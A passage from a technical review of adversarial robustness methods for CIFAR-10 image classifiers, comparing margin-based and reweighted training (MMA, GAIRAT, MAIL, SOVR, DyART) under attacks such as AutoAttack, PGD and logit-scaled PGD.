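Most of the difference came from attacking one wrong class at a time. On MMA's ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 50.12% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 50.26% with the untargeted DLR loss, but only 41.74% with the targeted DLR loss. Both untargeted attacks therefore overestimated the network's robustness by more than eight points. On Mądry's network, switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowered accuracy by only 1.75 points, from 46.03% to 44.28%.

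*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. An untargeted attack on the logit margin is meant to both lower the true class's logit and raise the highest rival's. If the gradients of these two terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even if that direction doesn't produce an adversarial example.

Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by up to 2 units, and the logits start at 3 for the true class and 1 for the rival. Raising the pixel at first lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1 per unit, so the logit margin shrinks by 2 per unit and the attack raises the pixel. After a third of a unit, the true logit levels off at 2 while the rival's keeps falling, so the attack gets stuck at a logit margin of 1.33. Lowering the pixel by 2 units would have succeeded, because the true logit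 would have risen to 3.5 but the rival's to 5. An attack that only tried to raise the rival's logit would have lowered the pixel from the start.

To measure the imbalance on a real image, Ma and colleagues take the pixel values where the two gradients have opposite signs and split them into two groups by which gradient is larger. They add up the absolute net gradient in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason for suspicion but doesn't measure robustness, since one of their networks was 11 points more robust than another despite having a higher ratio.

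Their Margin Decomposition (MD) attack works around the imbalance in two stages. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it only raises the rival class's logit or only lowers the true class's, alternating between restarts. For the remaining 80 steps, it attacks the full logit margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero.

They tested 17 defenses, including the same MMA network with d_max at 32 levels, and named MMA as one of six with imbalanced gradients. These are its accuracies in percent, with and without trying each wrong class in turn:

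| Attack loss | Untargeted | Each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 48.10 | 42.74 |
| DLR | 46.39 | 41.72 |
| Margin Decomposition | 43.82 | 41.45 |

PGD left accuracy at 47.96%, AutoAttack at 41.51%, and an ensemble containing both versions of MD at 41.34%.

The untargeted column may contain a mistake. It lists a clean accuracy of 84.48% for MMA and 84.36% for another defense, dynamic adversarial training, but 84.36% is MMA's clean accuracy in Ma and colleagues' other tables and in Ding's. If the two rows were swapped, MMA's untargeted figures are 51.34%, 51.20% and 44.94%. These would fit better with the roughly 50% that both Ding and Croce measured for untargeted attacks. They would also leave MD only 1.96 points below the best earlier untargeted attack, just short of the 2 points that qualified a defense for the list of six.

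The untargeted MD attack closes about two thirds of the accuracy gap between an ordinary attack on the logit margin and the strongest targeted attack. This only roughly indicates how much the imbalance matters, because MD also starts with much larger steps and may not fully overcome the imbalance. Choosing targets while keeping the ordinary loss closes 81% to 87% of the gap. The two remedies clearly overlap, since once an attack tries every class, decomposing the loss lowers accuracy by only 0.27 points more than targeted DLR does.

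It is less certain why MMA has this problem. Ma and colleagues argue that it keeps pushing back the nearest boundary until all the wrong classes are about equally far away, which evens out their logits. Label smoothing has a similar effect, because it trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. When they added label smoothing to adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell slightly under MD, from 44.70% to 44.54%. They did not run a similar experiment for MMA. If they are right, their explanation would also help explain why targets matter so much, because when the wrong classes have nearly equal logits, the highest logit does not reliably indicate which boundary is closest.

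The search used in training may have contributed. It is untargeted, and when it fails on an image, training drops that image from the robust loss. Images that only a targeted attack can break would then be trained only on the clean loss.

The same work also casts doubt on the SPSA check. SPSA follows an estimate of the gradient, so if the true gradient points in the wrong direction, an accurate estimate does too. Ma and colleagues found that SPSA with 8,192 samples per step succeeded less often than PGD on four other defenses with strongly imbalanced gradients. On three of these, they ran SPSA with the MD losses, which raised its success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points.

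### The ℓ2 networks and DDN training

In ℓ2, AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy by only 0.09 points, but the network it tested had the smallest d_max of the ℓ2 versions, 1.0. PGD misses more adversarial examples on MMA networks as d_max grows. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, transferred attacks lowered accuracy by a further 0.20 points with d_max at 12 levels, 1.85 points at 20 and 3.02 points at 32. In ℓ2 with d_max at 3.0, they lowered it by 0.03 points at a budget of 0.5 and by 4.22 points at a budget of 2.0. The good AutoAttack result in ℓ2 therefore applies to a small d_max tested at a small budget, and is little evidence that versions with a larger d_max would hold up as well.

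DDN-based training, like MMA, trains on an approximately shortest perturbation for each image, but it caps the perturbation's length, whereas MMA drops images whose perturbation exceeds the threshold. If the attack fails, DDN training uses the clean image. Ding and colleagues regard DDN training as more or less a special case of their method.

AutoAttack reduced the DDN network's accuracy to 66.44%. Ding and colleagues' own attacks had already reduced it to 66.51%, only 0.07 points higher, so most of the drop from the published 67.6%, which is larger than MMA's, was known before AutoAttack. Both ℓ2 networks were about as robust as Ding's attacks had indicated. The DDN network is 0.35 points more robust than MMA's and one point more accurate on clean images, but it is also wider, so these differences are little evidence that its training method is better.

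Neither clearly beats adversarial training with a fixed budget. Ding's network trained with a fixed budget of 0.5 has the same architecture as the MMA network. Its robust accuracy under the original attacks was 0.6 points lower, and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher. Croce and Hein also tested an adversarially trained network from 2020, which had 67.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.67% clean accuracy.

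### Did the mean margin grow?

Robust accuracy at a single budget is not what MMA sets out to improve. Its aim is a larger mean margin. The original ℓ∞ results cover eight budgets from 4 to 32 levels, enough to estimate the area under the robustness curve by the trapezoid rule:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Mean margin up to 32 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 8.1 levels |
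| Adversarial training, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 8.8 levels |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 8.9 levels |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 9.3 levels |

On these figures, MMA does better than ordinary adversarial training at a similar clean accuracy, but worse than TRADES. MMA's mean margin of 8.9 levels must be too high, though, because it was calculated using a robust accuracy at 8 levels that was 5.7 points too high. This estimate also depends heavily on the transferred attacks. With PGD alone, it rises to 11.3 levels, while the estimate for adversarial training at ε = 8 stays at 8.1.

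Ding and colleagues measured the mean ℓ2 length of successful Carlini-Wagner perturbations. MMA with d_max = 2.0 reached 1.03, and adversarial training with ε = 1.0 reached 1.01, with nearly the same clean accuracy. At higher settings, MMA had a better trade-off between perturbation length and clean accuracy. With d_max = 3.0, it had a mean of 1.09 and 81.2% clean accuracy, while adversarial training needed ε = 1.5 to reach a mean of 1.11 and had only 76.0% clean accuracy. This is the best evidence for MMA's central claim, but it comes from one attack on one of the networks that were hardest to evaluate with PGD.

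Xu and colleagues provide a stronger test in ℓ∞. They trained both methods themselves on a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, and ran AutoAttack at five budgets:

| Training | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |

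MMA does worse than adversarial training at every budget. The area under the curve up to 16 levels, estimated with the trapezoid rule, is about 7.3 levels for MMA and 8.3 for adversarial training, so MMA also does worse by its own criterion.

The area only covers perturbations up to 16 levels, and MMA is very unlikely to catch up beyond that. Only 13.78% of its images survive at 16 levels. To make up one level in the mean margin, the margins of those images would have to average more than 23 levels, even if none of the adversarially trained network's surviving images had a margin above 16.

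The comparison may have put MMA at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues were testing it against their own method. They tuned every method for accuracy at 8 levels, not for the mean margin. They also chose when to stop training by accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, the kind of attack that overstates MMA's robustness. Ding and colleagues had instead kept the version of each network with the largest average margin. A different d_max or stopping rule might have narrowed the gap. But the retrained MMA network was 44.02% accurate at 8 levels under AutoAttack, 2.6 points higher than the one Ding and colleagues released, so there is no sign that careless training explains MMA's poor results.

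## Weighting training examples by their estimated margin

MMA gives each training image its own perturbation budget. GAIRAT and MAIL, two defenses published in 2021, use the same budget for every image but multiply each image's loss by a weight. Images that seem closer to the decision boundary get larger weights.

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that such weights are necessary because networks have limited capacity. Networks that can fit every ordinary training image still misclassify many perturbed ones after 100 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore want training to concentrate on the images that attacks can most easily cause the network to misclassify. An ordinary loss already gives hard images some extra emphasis, because it is largest on them. But adversarial training trains the network to avoid large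 losses on perturbed images, so they think the loss no longer shows clearly which images matter.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT, short for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, estimates an image's margin by counting PGD steps. Before each of K steps, it checks whether the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, and κ is the number of checks the image passes. The weight is

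w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Training then rescales the weights within each batch so that they add up to 1. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which is ordinary adversarial training. The main experiments used K = 10 and λ = 0, which give these weights before rescaling:

| Checks passed (κ) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
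| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

A misclassified image therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one that passes every check. The weights apply only after the first 60 of 120 training passes, because the boundary of a barely trained network is a poor guide to which images are hard. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2.

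The number of PGD steps needed to break an image, κ, is a crude measure of its distance from the boundary. With the step size of 0.007 and budget of 0.031 used in training, PGD can get from the original image to the edge of the budget in five steps. Images with κ = 5 and κ = 9 may therefore be equally far from the boundary, with the attack taking longer to find a way across it for the second, but the first has about 1,500 times the weight. The highest value, κ = 10, is also ambiguous because it includes both images that PGD breaks on the tenth step and images that it doesn't break at all.

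The published results looked strong. At the end of training, a WideResNet-32-10 trained with GAIRAT had 53.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was only about a percentage point lower with GAIRAT. Running PGD for up to 100 steps made little difference.

However, these attacks all followed the cross-entropy gradient. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues mention that a Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of smaller networks to around 40%, with or without the weights. They blamed a mismatch between the training and test attacks. Gao and colleagues also suspected a mismatch, but when they trained GAIRAT on Carlini-Wagner examples, its accuracy under that attack was still poor. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

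### Gaps in predicted probability

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected that the step count depends on the route an attack takes. GAIRAT would have treated one of their example images as safe because it survived 50 steps of PGD, but a version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size caused it to be misclassified at the 15th step.

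Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the gap between two predicted probabilities instead:

PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ · (PM − β) ) )

Here p_y is the true class's probability, γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the gap grows, and β is the gap at which the weight is one half. MAIL can measure the gap on the clean image or the perturbed one, and using the perturbed image worked slightly better. With γ = 10 and β = 0.5, an image on the decision boundary has a weight of 0.99 and one with a gap of 0.9 has a weight of 0.02.

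The sign of β is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give a bias of β = −0.5 for the version based on ordinary adversarial training. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, who worked from the released code, give β = 0.5 in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022). The positive value is more plausible, because −0.5 would give an image on the boundary a weight of only 0.007.

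The probability gap changes smoothly and doesn't depend on how many steps the attack took, but it still depends on which perturbed image the attack found and on the scale of the logits. For the logits 3, 1 and 0.5 used earlier, the gap is 0.71 and the weight is 0.11. Doubling the logits raises the gap to 0.96 and lowers the weight to 0.01, even though the boundary hasn't moved.

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), a related method from 2020, weights a different part of the loss. It adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, and multiplies this penalty by 1 − p_y, with p_y measured on the clean image. If p_y is 0.9, the penalty shrinks to a tenth, but the loss on the perturbed image keeps its full weight.

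### Multiplying the logits by 10

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its logits by a constant inside the attack. The constant changes only how PGD searches, not which classes the network predicts. They also attacked a network from friendly adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images that have only just crossed the boundary. These are the accuracies under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, in percent:

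| Training | Logits unchanged | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

The same change made the attack stronger against GAIRAT and weaker against the other two networks. The figures for unchanged logits come from the original GAIRAT paper, so the GAIRAT row compares different training runs. But repeated runs typically differed by only about half a point, which can't explain a ten-point drop.

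An attacker can choose any scale, so a fair comparison uses the worst scale for each network. Hitaj and colleagues tried scales from 0.01 to 100 and found that the worst was 10 for GAIRAT and 1 for the other two networks. When both networks are attacked at the same scale, GAIRAT appears to lead ordinary adversarial training by 7 points at a scale of 1 and to trail it by almost 9 at a scale of 10. With each network at its worst scale, GAIRAT trails by 2.8 points, and a longer attack with five restarts gave the same gap.

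More steps would not have revealed the problem. According to Hitaj and colleagues, even 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Why a larger scale helps the attack

Atzmon's network had logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanished, and dividing them restored it. GAIRAT has the opposite problem, because its logits are too close together. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

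Σ over j ≠ y of p_j · ( ∇z_j − ∇z_y ),

so each wrong class pulls the attack toward itself in proportion to its probability. The following example is a derivation from this formula with invented logits, not a measurement on GAIRAT.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, one rival has 0.8 and the other eight classes have 0. Among the wrong classes, the rival's share of the gradient weight is

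e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 8) = 2.23 / 10.23 = 22%.

The other 78% goes to classes much farther behind. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to e^8 / (e^8 + 8) = 99.7%.

This can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit raises the rival's logit by 1, lowers each of the other eight by 0.5 and leaves the true class's unchanged. The nearest boundary is 0.2 units up, where the rival's logit equals the true class's. At the original scale, the net pull is 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 0.5 = −0.17, so PGD lowers the pixel. Another class would catch up only after 2 units in that direction, so with a budget of 1 unit the attack fails. At ten times the scale, the pull is almost +1, so PGD raises the pixel and the attack succeeds.

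The logit margins that Kanai and colleagues measured may explain why the same change weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training. On a WideResNet-34-10, the mean logit margin of perturbed training images was 6.96 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.72 with GAIRAT. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises these margins to about 70 and 7. At a margin of 70, standard software rounds part of the cross-entropy gradient to zero, which doesn't happen at 7. The averages come from training images and a slightly different network, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

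### Results under AutoAttack

Several groups have since trained these defenses themselves and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MAIL has two versions in these tests, one based on ordinary adversarial training and one on TRADES. Robust accuracies are in percent:

| Study and network | Adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL | TRADES | MAIL with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 44.90 | 33.35 | 44.22 | 48.10 | 50.60 |
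| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 48.46 | 40.30 | 47.10 | 53.40 | 53.90 |
| Kanai and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 48.8 | – |
| Kanai and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 52.9 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 53.20 | 38.16 | – | 54.28 | 50.14 |

GAIRAT is 8 to 15 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training in every row. The plain version of MAIL is also less robust in every row, including the two from the MAIL paper. That paper's WideResNet had led adversarial training by more than 9 points under 100-step PGD.

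The gain from combining MAIL with TRADES isn't well established, because it depends so much on who trains the network. The combination beat TRADES by 2.5 points and 0.5 points when its designers trained both, but scored 4.1 points lower than TRADES when Xu and colleagues did. The 0.5-point gain also came with 2.4 points less clean accuracy. As with MMA, the comparison by Xu and colleagues may have put this version at a disadvantage.

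GAIRAT had lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training at all five budgets that Xu and colleagues tested, not only at 8 levels. It scored 76.72% against 79.08% at 2 levels, and 7.55% against 16.12% at 16. The areas under the accuracy curves up to 16 levels give mean margins of about 6.8 levels for GAIRAT, 8.3 for adversarial training and 8.1 for MAIL with TRADES. GAIRAT's mean margin was smaller than adversarial training's even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

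MART held up better. In the same tests, it was within half a point of adversarial training at 8 levels and more than 2 points ahead at 12 and 16. Its mean margin up to 16 levels was almost the same.

### The 59% figure

The AutoAttack result that Zhang and colleagues reported looks far better, at 59.64% on a WideResNet-28-10, but that network trained on an additional 500,000 images labeled by another classifier. Robust self-training, an earlier method without GAIRAT's weights, scored 59.53% with the same extra images and architecture, so the reweighted version scored only 0.11 points higher.

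The network also used the weights differently. Its loss combined cross-entropy on the clean image with a penalty on how much the outputs change under attack:

w · (change under PGD) + (1 − w) · (change under a Carlini-Wagner attack).

The two weights add to 1, so a small w shifts an image's penalty from one attack to the other, whereas in GAIRAT a small w nearly removes the image from training. This network was also trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, unlike GAIRAT. The 59.64% result shows that a network trained with extra data and a modified TRADES loss can be robust, but it is very weak evidence about GAIRAT.

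### Shrinking the margins of easy images

Kanai and colleagues plotted histograms of logit margins on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images to see how the weights affect a network. With ordinary adversarial training, the histogram has two peaks, one near zero for difficult images and another at larger margins for easy ones. With GAIRAT or MAIL, it has a single sharp peak near zero. The weights had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

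This happens because GAIRAT almost stops training on an image once it looks safe, so little keeps the image's logits apart while the network adjusts to other images. The peak disappeared even though Kanai and colleagues used λ = 3, a mild setting that still gives the safest images about 2% of the full weight.

This table compares mean logit margins with accuracy (in percent) under four attacks on a ResNet-18, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last row shows the paper's own method, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR).

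| Training | Mean logit margin | PGD | PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. The gradient-free SPSA attack lowers GAIRAT's accuracy almost 15 points further than PGD does, a sign of gradient masking. On the adversarially trained network, SPSA is weaker than PGD. GAIRAT and MAIL also have the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods compared, although the gradients of their individual logits are comparatively large. This fits the ten-class example, in which the contributions of different classes to the gradient partly cancel.

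Kanai and colleagues group MART with the reweighting methods whose margins shrink, but MART's mean logit margin is close to that of adversarial training. The difference from GAIRAT makes sense because MART never removes the main loss on easy images.

A small logit margin matters only in relation to how fast the logits can change. Kanai and colleagues count an image as potentially misclassified if its logit margin is smaller than

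ε · ( largest gradient norm of any logit + gradient norm of the true class's logit ).

If those norms are 20 and 15, for example, a budget of 8/255 requires a logit margin of at least 1.1. The reweighting methods mostly had more images below the required margin than adversarial training did, and methods with many test images below it had low accuracy under AutoAttack. An image that meets the requirement can still be vulnerable, because the required margin, like the linear margin estimate, is calculated from gradients at a single point.

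### A loss that raises small margins

Instead of weights, SOVR uses a different loss for difficult images. It applies ordinary cross-entropy to the easier images in each batch and a one-vs-the-rest loss to those with the smallest logit margins, which were 40% of the batch for the ResNet-18. The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

one-vs-the-rest loss = −z_y + Σ over all k of log( 1 + exp(z_k) ).

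Kanai and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the one-vs-the-rest loss in a simplified problem where the logits of one image start at zero and move freely to reduce the loss. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit margin shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so after a long time t the margin grows like log t. Under the one-vs-the-rest loss, the true class's logit rises like log t and every other logit falls at the same rate, so the margin grows like 2 log t.

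The logit margin grows as log t, where t is training time, and multiplying cross-entropy by a weight w only changes this to log(wt). A weight of 10 therefore adds about 2.3 to the margin, but no weight can double the margin's growth. In actual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the one-vs-the-rest loss produced logit margins 1.87 times as large as cross-entropy did.

SOVR's network had larger logit margins than the adversarially trained one without much larger gradients, which suggests that the boundary moved outward. Larger logit margins alone would be weak evidence of this. SOVR's higher accuracy under AutoAttack also supports it, with gains over adversarial training of 1.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.2 points on a WideResNet-34-10. Under PGD, SOVR was less accurate than adversarial training, while gradient masking usually has the opposite effect.

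The gain is small, and TRADES achieves most of it. On CIFAR-10, SOVR beat TRADES by 0.6 points with the ResNet-18 and 0.2 with the WideResNet. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, SOVR was 0.9 points behind. Combining the two methods gave the best robust accuracy on each dataset, but never beat TRADES alone by more than 1.5 points. SOVR also adds two settings that need tuning, though it roughly matched or beat adversarial training at every setting tested.

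### When a logit margin can stand in for distance

Along the straight line from an image to the nearest boundary point, the logit margin falls from its starting value to zero. The starting value must therefore equal the distance multiplied by the average slope along that line:

logit margin = d(x) · average slope.

A larger logit margin means a larger input margin if the average slope is about the same for every image, but the two can disagree if the slope varies widely. Suppose image A has an input margin of 5 levels and an average slope of 0.4 per level, and image B has an input margin of 9 levels and an average slope of 0.15. Their logit margins are 2 and 1.35, so A looks safer although it is closer to the boundary.

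Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the input margin and the logit margin rank all images in the same order. They proved that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every budget, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the images an attacker can break from those that are safe. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can break A but not B, and any cutoff low enough to count B as safe also counts A as safe.

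Real networks meet the condition only approximately. For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models tested, a logit-margin cutoff that caught 95% of the images breakable at 8/255 also flagged 13% to 33% of the safe ones. For the other two, MMA and the model of Xu and colleagues, a cutoff that caught 95% flagged about 83% of the safe images, which makes the logit margin almost useless as a warning. Of the 17, MART met the condition least closely. The comparison included no GAIRAT or MAIL model.

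Limiting how fast the logits can change does not guarantee consistency, because it only prevents the slope from being too steep. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when a network's feature layers scale each image's distance to the boundary by about the same factor. They trained a small additional network on 5,000 training images to predict the input margin from the features. Its predictions raised the rank agreement (Kendall's τ) from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other exception. Both models' features therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin does not capture.

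MMA's logit margins may agree poorly with the measured distances partly because the distances are inaccurate. Ngnawé and colleagues measured them with untargeted FAB, which overstated MMA's robust accuracy at 8/255 by almost 5 points compared with targeted FAB. Such errors would lower the agreement even if the logit margins were a good guide to the true distances.

Margin consistency also doesn't justify comparing margins between networks, because their slopes can differ. On SVHN, Kanai and colleagues found a mean logit margin of 9.32 for a method that weights images by the uncertainty of their predictions, and 7.59 for SOVR. But SOVR was slightly more robust under AutoAttack, at 48.5% against 47.6%.

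Setting training weights by the logit margin or the probability gap is even riskier, because the weights change the quantity they depend on. A finished network may rank its images well, but MAIL needs a good ranking throughout training, while it is reducing the weight of every image with a large gap. Once most logit margins lie in a narrow peak near zero, as in Kanai's histograms, small differences in slope can put images in the wrong order.

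## Dynamics-Aware Robust Training

GAIRAT estimates how close an image is to the decision boundary from step counts, and MAIL does so from probability gaps. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, instead searches for a nearby boundary point, measures the distance to it, and follows the gradient of that distance. Its gains are small, but they hold up under AutoAttack, unlike most of the gains described so far.

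### How fast the boundary moves

Each training update moves the decision boundary, which slightly changes every image's margin. Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process and define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin changes. By the formula given for MMA, this speed equals the rate of change of the logit margin F at the nearest boundary point, divided by the slope of F there. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

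The network uses the same weights for every image, so an update that increases one image's margin can reduce another's. Suppose F has a slope of 0.1 per brightness level at the boundary points of images A and B. If an update raises F by 0.04 at A's boundary point and lowers it by 0.02 at B's, A's margin grows by 0.4 levels and B's shrinks by 0.2.

To see how often this happens in adversarial training, Xu and colleagues took two partly trained ResNet-18s. One had received only ordinary training, with 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other had received adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD. They then trained each adversarially for one step on a single batch and calculated the boundary's speed for the images in that batch that the network classified correctly. Among those with margins below 8 levels, the boundary moved toward 28.8% of the images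 on the first network and 29.4% on the second, even though the update was computed from a batch that included them.

This fits Ding and colleagues' theorem about fixed budgets, since the training budget of 8 levels was larger than these images' margins. Competition between images is another possible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The percentages also don't measure how much harm these movements do, because Xu and colleagues rescaled the speeds so that the largest was 1, and a boundary that approaches an image in one step may retreat in the next. Over a whole training run with each method, the share of vulnerable images with negative speed fell but never reached zero, and it was consistently lower for DyART. On the network with ordinary training, one step of DyART moved the boundary toward 15.3% of the images with margins below 4 levels, compared with 29.2% for adversarial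 training. A method that follows the margin's gradient should do better on this measure, so the result mainly confirms that the gradient and the search work roughly as intended.

### A cost on small margins

DyART adds the exponential penalty mentioned earlier to the cross-entropy loss on clean images. For a correctly classified image with margin d, it is

h(d) = exp(−αd) / α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

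The threshold r₀ stops training from enlarging margins that are already large, and a larger α puts more emphasis on the smallest margins. A constant λ sets the weight of the cost relative to cross-entropy. The gradient of the cost with respect to the weights θ is

∇θ h = −exp(−αd) · ∇θF / ‖∇F‖q,

where ‖∇F‖q is the slope of F with respect to the image, and both gradients are taken at the nearest boundary point. MMA treats this slope as a constant. DyART recalculates it for every image, so its updates follow the gradient of the margin itself.

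The exponential is meant to reduce conflicts between images. For example, one image might have a margin of 2 levels and another a margin of 14. Without weighting, an update that shrinks the first margin by 1 unit and widens the second by 1.1 units would lower the total loss. With the CIFAR-10 setting of α = 3, the weights are exp(−3 × 2/255) = 0.98 and exp(−3 × 14/255) = 0.85, so the same update would raise the loss.

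But a gain of 1.2 units for the second image would be enough to make the update worthwhile again. The weights are this similar because margins are measured on a scale where the full range of brightness is 1. With r₀ at 16 levels, the weight falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, while GAIRAT's weights differ by a factor of about 22,000. A twofold difference in slope between two images therefore affects their weights more than the exponential can.

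Removing the exponential barely changed robust accuracy at a budget of 8 levels. Accuracy was 54.78% with α = 0, which gives every margin below the threshold the same weight before the division by slope, and 54.69% with α = 3. The exponential raised clean accuracy by half a point but lowered robust accuracy at 16 levels by 0.8 points. These results give little support to Brooks and colleagues, who list the exponential penalty among the components that help most.

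### The soft boundary and the search

DyART uses FAB to look for the nearest boundary point. To avoid computing a separate gradient for every class at each step, it replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rivals, as MMA does, but adds a constant β that controls how closely the combination matches the highest logit:

soft logit margin = z_y − (1/β) · log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β · z_j).

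Each step then needs one gradient, regardless of the number of classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, 20 steps take about 20 backward passes instead of 4,000.

MMA's soft logit margin uses β = 1. DyART sets β to 5, which makes it more accurate. For the logits 3, 1 and 0.5, the real logit margin is 2, and DyART's soft margin is 1.98, compared with 1.53 for MMA's. With ten classes, DyART's soft margin is at most log(9)/5 ≈ 0.44 below the real logit margin. As in MMA, the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the margin.

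That guarantee applies to the nearest point on the soft boundary, which the search may not find. Suppose an image's margin is 6 levels and its distance to the soft boundary is 5.5. If the search stops at a farther point on the soft boundary, 7 levels away, DyART uses 7 as the distance, which is more than the true margin of 6.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the points met conditions that the nearest boundary point must meet. In ℓ∞, the logit margin must have zero slope with respect to any pixel value that has changed by less than the maximum. Otherwise, changing that value further would lower the margin and allow a smaller perturbation. With 100 steps of FAB on the exact boundary, about 85% of the points approximately met this condition and two simpler ones. With 20 steps, hardly any did. They measured speed with 100 steps, using only the points that passed, but training uses 20 steps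 and skips the slope condition.

About 95% of the points found in training meet the two simpler conditions: the point lies close to the soft boundary, and the largest pixel changes go in the right direction. DyART discards the other points and uses only the clean loss on their images for that step, much as MMA leaves an image out of its robust loss when its search fails. The margin gradient is exact at a true nearest point, even if it is only locally nearest, but DyART usually computes the gradient at a point that is only approximately nearest.

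### Results under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues trained DyART and competing defenses on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a WideResNet-28-10, and the same weight averaging. One of these defenses, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The last column gives an estimate of the mean margin in brightness levels, calculated with the trapezoid rule and ignoring everything beyond 16 levels. The other figures are accuracies in percent.

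| Training | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels | 16 levels | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 | 8.3 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 78.33 | 70.82 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 | 8.5 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 | 8.6 |
| DyART (α = 3, r₀ = 16 levels) | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 | 8.6 |
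| DyART (α = 5, r₀ = 20 levels) | 83.94 | 77.79 | 70.77 | 54.39 | 37.59 | 23.61 | 8.7 |

The fourth row, the main published result, is 1.5 points above adversarial training at 8 levels, with almost the same clean accuracy. It leads TRADES up to 8 levels, but TRADES leads at 12 and 16. Their mean margins are 8.62 and 8.57 levels, a difference too small to rank them. TRADES has slightly more images with margins above 16 levels, and if those margins exceed 16 by 6 or 7 levels on average, the two means would be equal.

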